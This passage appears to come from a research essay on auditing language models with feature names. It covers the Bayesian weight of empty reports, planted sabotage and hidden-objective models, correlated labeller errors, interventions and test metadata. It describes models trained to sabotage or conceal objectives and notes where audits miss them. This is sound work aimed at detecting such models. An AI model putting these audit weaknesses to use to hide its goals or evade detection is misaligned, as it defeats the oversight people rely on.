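Anthropic's researchers used free-text descriptions the same way when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or other languages. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to champagne. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The training data would have confirmed the main idea even if most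 details in the descriptions had been wrong.

A name becomes a *certificate* when an auditor uses it to show that something is absent, as in "no state has a name like 'blackmail', so the model has no state for blackmail". The search returned no states to inspect, so checking this claim would mean examining all the model's states without relying on their names. The conclusion would then no longer depend on the names. Random checks of the names are too coarse to replace this examination.

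The win rates above show how little an empty report can mean. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective like the planted one. The auditor runs an agent that would find such an objective 12% of the time and would never report one that isn't there. If the agent finds nothing, the probability should fall to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.47 .$$

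If the runs failed independently, twenty empty reports would lower it to about 7%. But all twenty would use the same tools on the same model, so whatever made the first run fail would probably affect the others.

When auditors find nothing, their report can still be useful if it includes how often the same search finds things that are there. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether the search was careful or was never likely to work.

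### What the safeguards catch

To estimate that rate, researchers can plant states or behaviours of known meaning and count how many the auditor finds. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models they had trained to sabotage the company and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and raised no alarm about the harmless models. This is encouraging, but with only three saboteurs tested, the procedure could still miss up to 63% of such models (95% confidence). Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a larger set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

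Planted tests show when a tool doesn't work on the kind of thing planted. They are much weaker evidence about other kinds, and planted behaviour may be easier to find than the real thing. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Marks and colleagues did train their model to hide its objective, but the training data stated the facts that it relied on. Planted tests also become less useful once the answer is public, because an AI auditor may learn it in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to choose an auditor that didn't know about the game.

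Using two labellers catches errors that only one of them makes. Suppose each gets 10% of the names wrong, and a person rechecks every state on which they disagree. The benefit depends on how often both make the same mistake:

| States on which both labellers make the same mistake | Share of each labeller's errors that the recheck catches |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 8% | 20% |

If the errors were independent, the two labellers would both be wrong on about 1% of states, and often in different ways, so the recheck would catch at least 90% of the errors. But the errors of two different language models may be far from independent. Karne found that the features were less reliable in Serbian both with names written by Claude Sonnet and with names written by Gemini Flash Lite. The eleven models that Larson and Leach used also differed, with some reading only the image of a page, some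 only its text and some both. None caught even a quarter of the wrong labels, because they had all learned from those labels.

Giving the labellers different evidence should therefore help more than using different models. One labeller could work from English examples and another from Serbian ones, or one from the feature's inputs and another from its effects. A labelling model may also have a stake in the audit's result.

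Intervening on a state catches names that fit its inputs but are wrong about what it does. If changing a feature named "flattery" has no effect on how much the model flatters people, the auditor knows not to use it to explain flattery. But the results can be confusing even when the name seems right. When Marks and colleagues amplified and suppressed the features for reward-model errors, the size of the effect usually made sense, but the direction often didn't. For some behaviours, amplifying such a feature made the behaviour much *less* likely, and they don't know why. They could find the relevant features by ignoring the direction and using large interventions, but they doubt that the same settings would work elsewhere.

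An auditor who intervenes on a feature also needs a behaviour to watch. Marks and colleagues already had transcripts of the model adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor who has never seen a model sabotage anything would have to guess which situation would make a sabotage feature matter, and a feature that has no effect in the situations the auditor tries may still have one in another.

The easiest safeguard is to publish each name with its score, the text and model version it was tested on, and the date of the test. For example, an entry might read: "harmful requests; precision 0.2, recall 0.8; English web pages; model version of May 2026; tested 7 October 2026". An auditor who wanted to use this name on Serbian chat logs, or on a version of the model released in August, would see that it hadn't been tested there. If the labeller and the scorer made the same mistake, the score would be high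 anyway and the record wouldn't reveal it. But an auditor could report that no state whose name was tested on Serbian text matches "threats", and add how many of the 10 million states have no such test.
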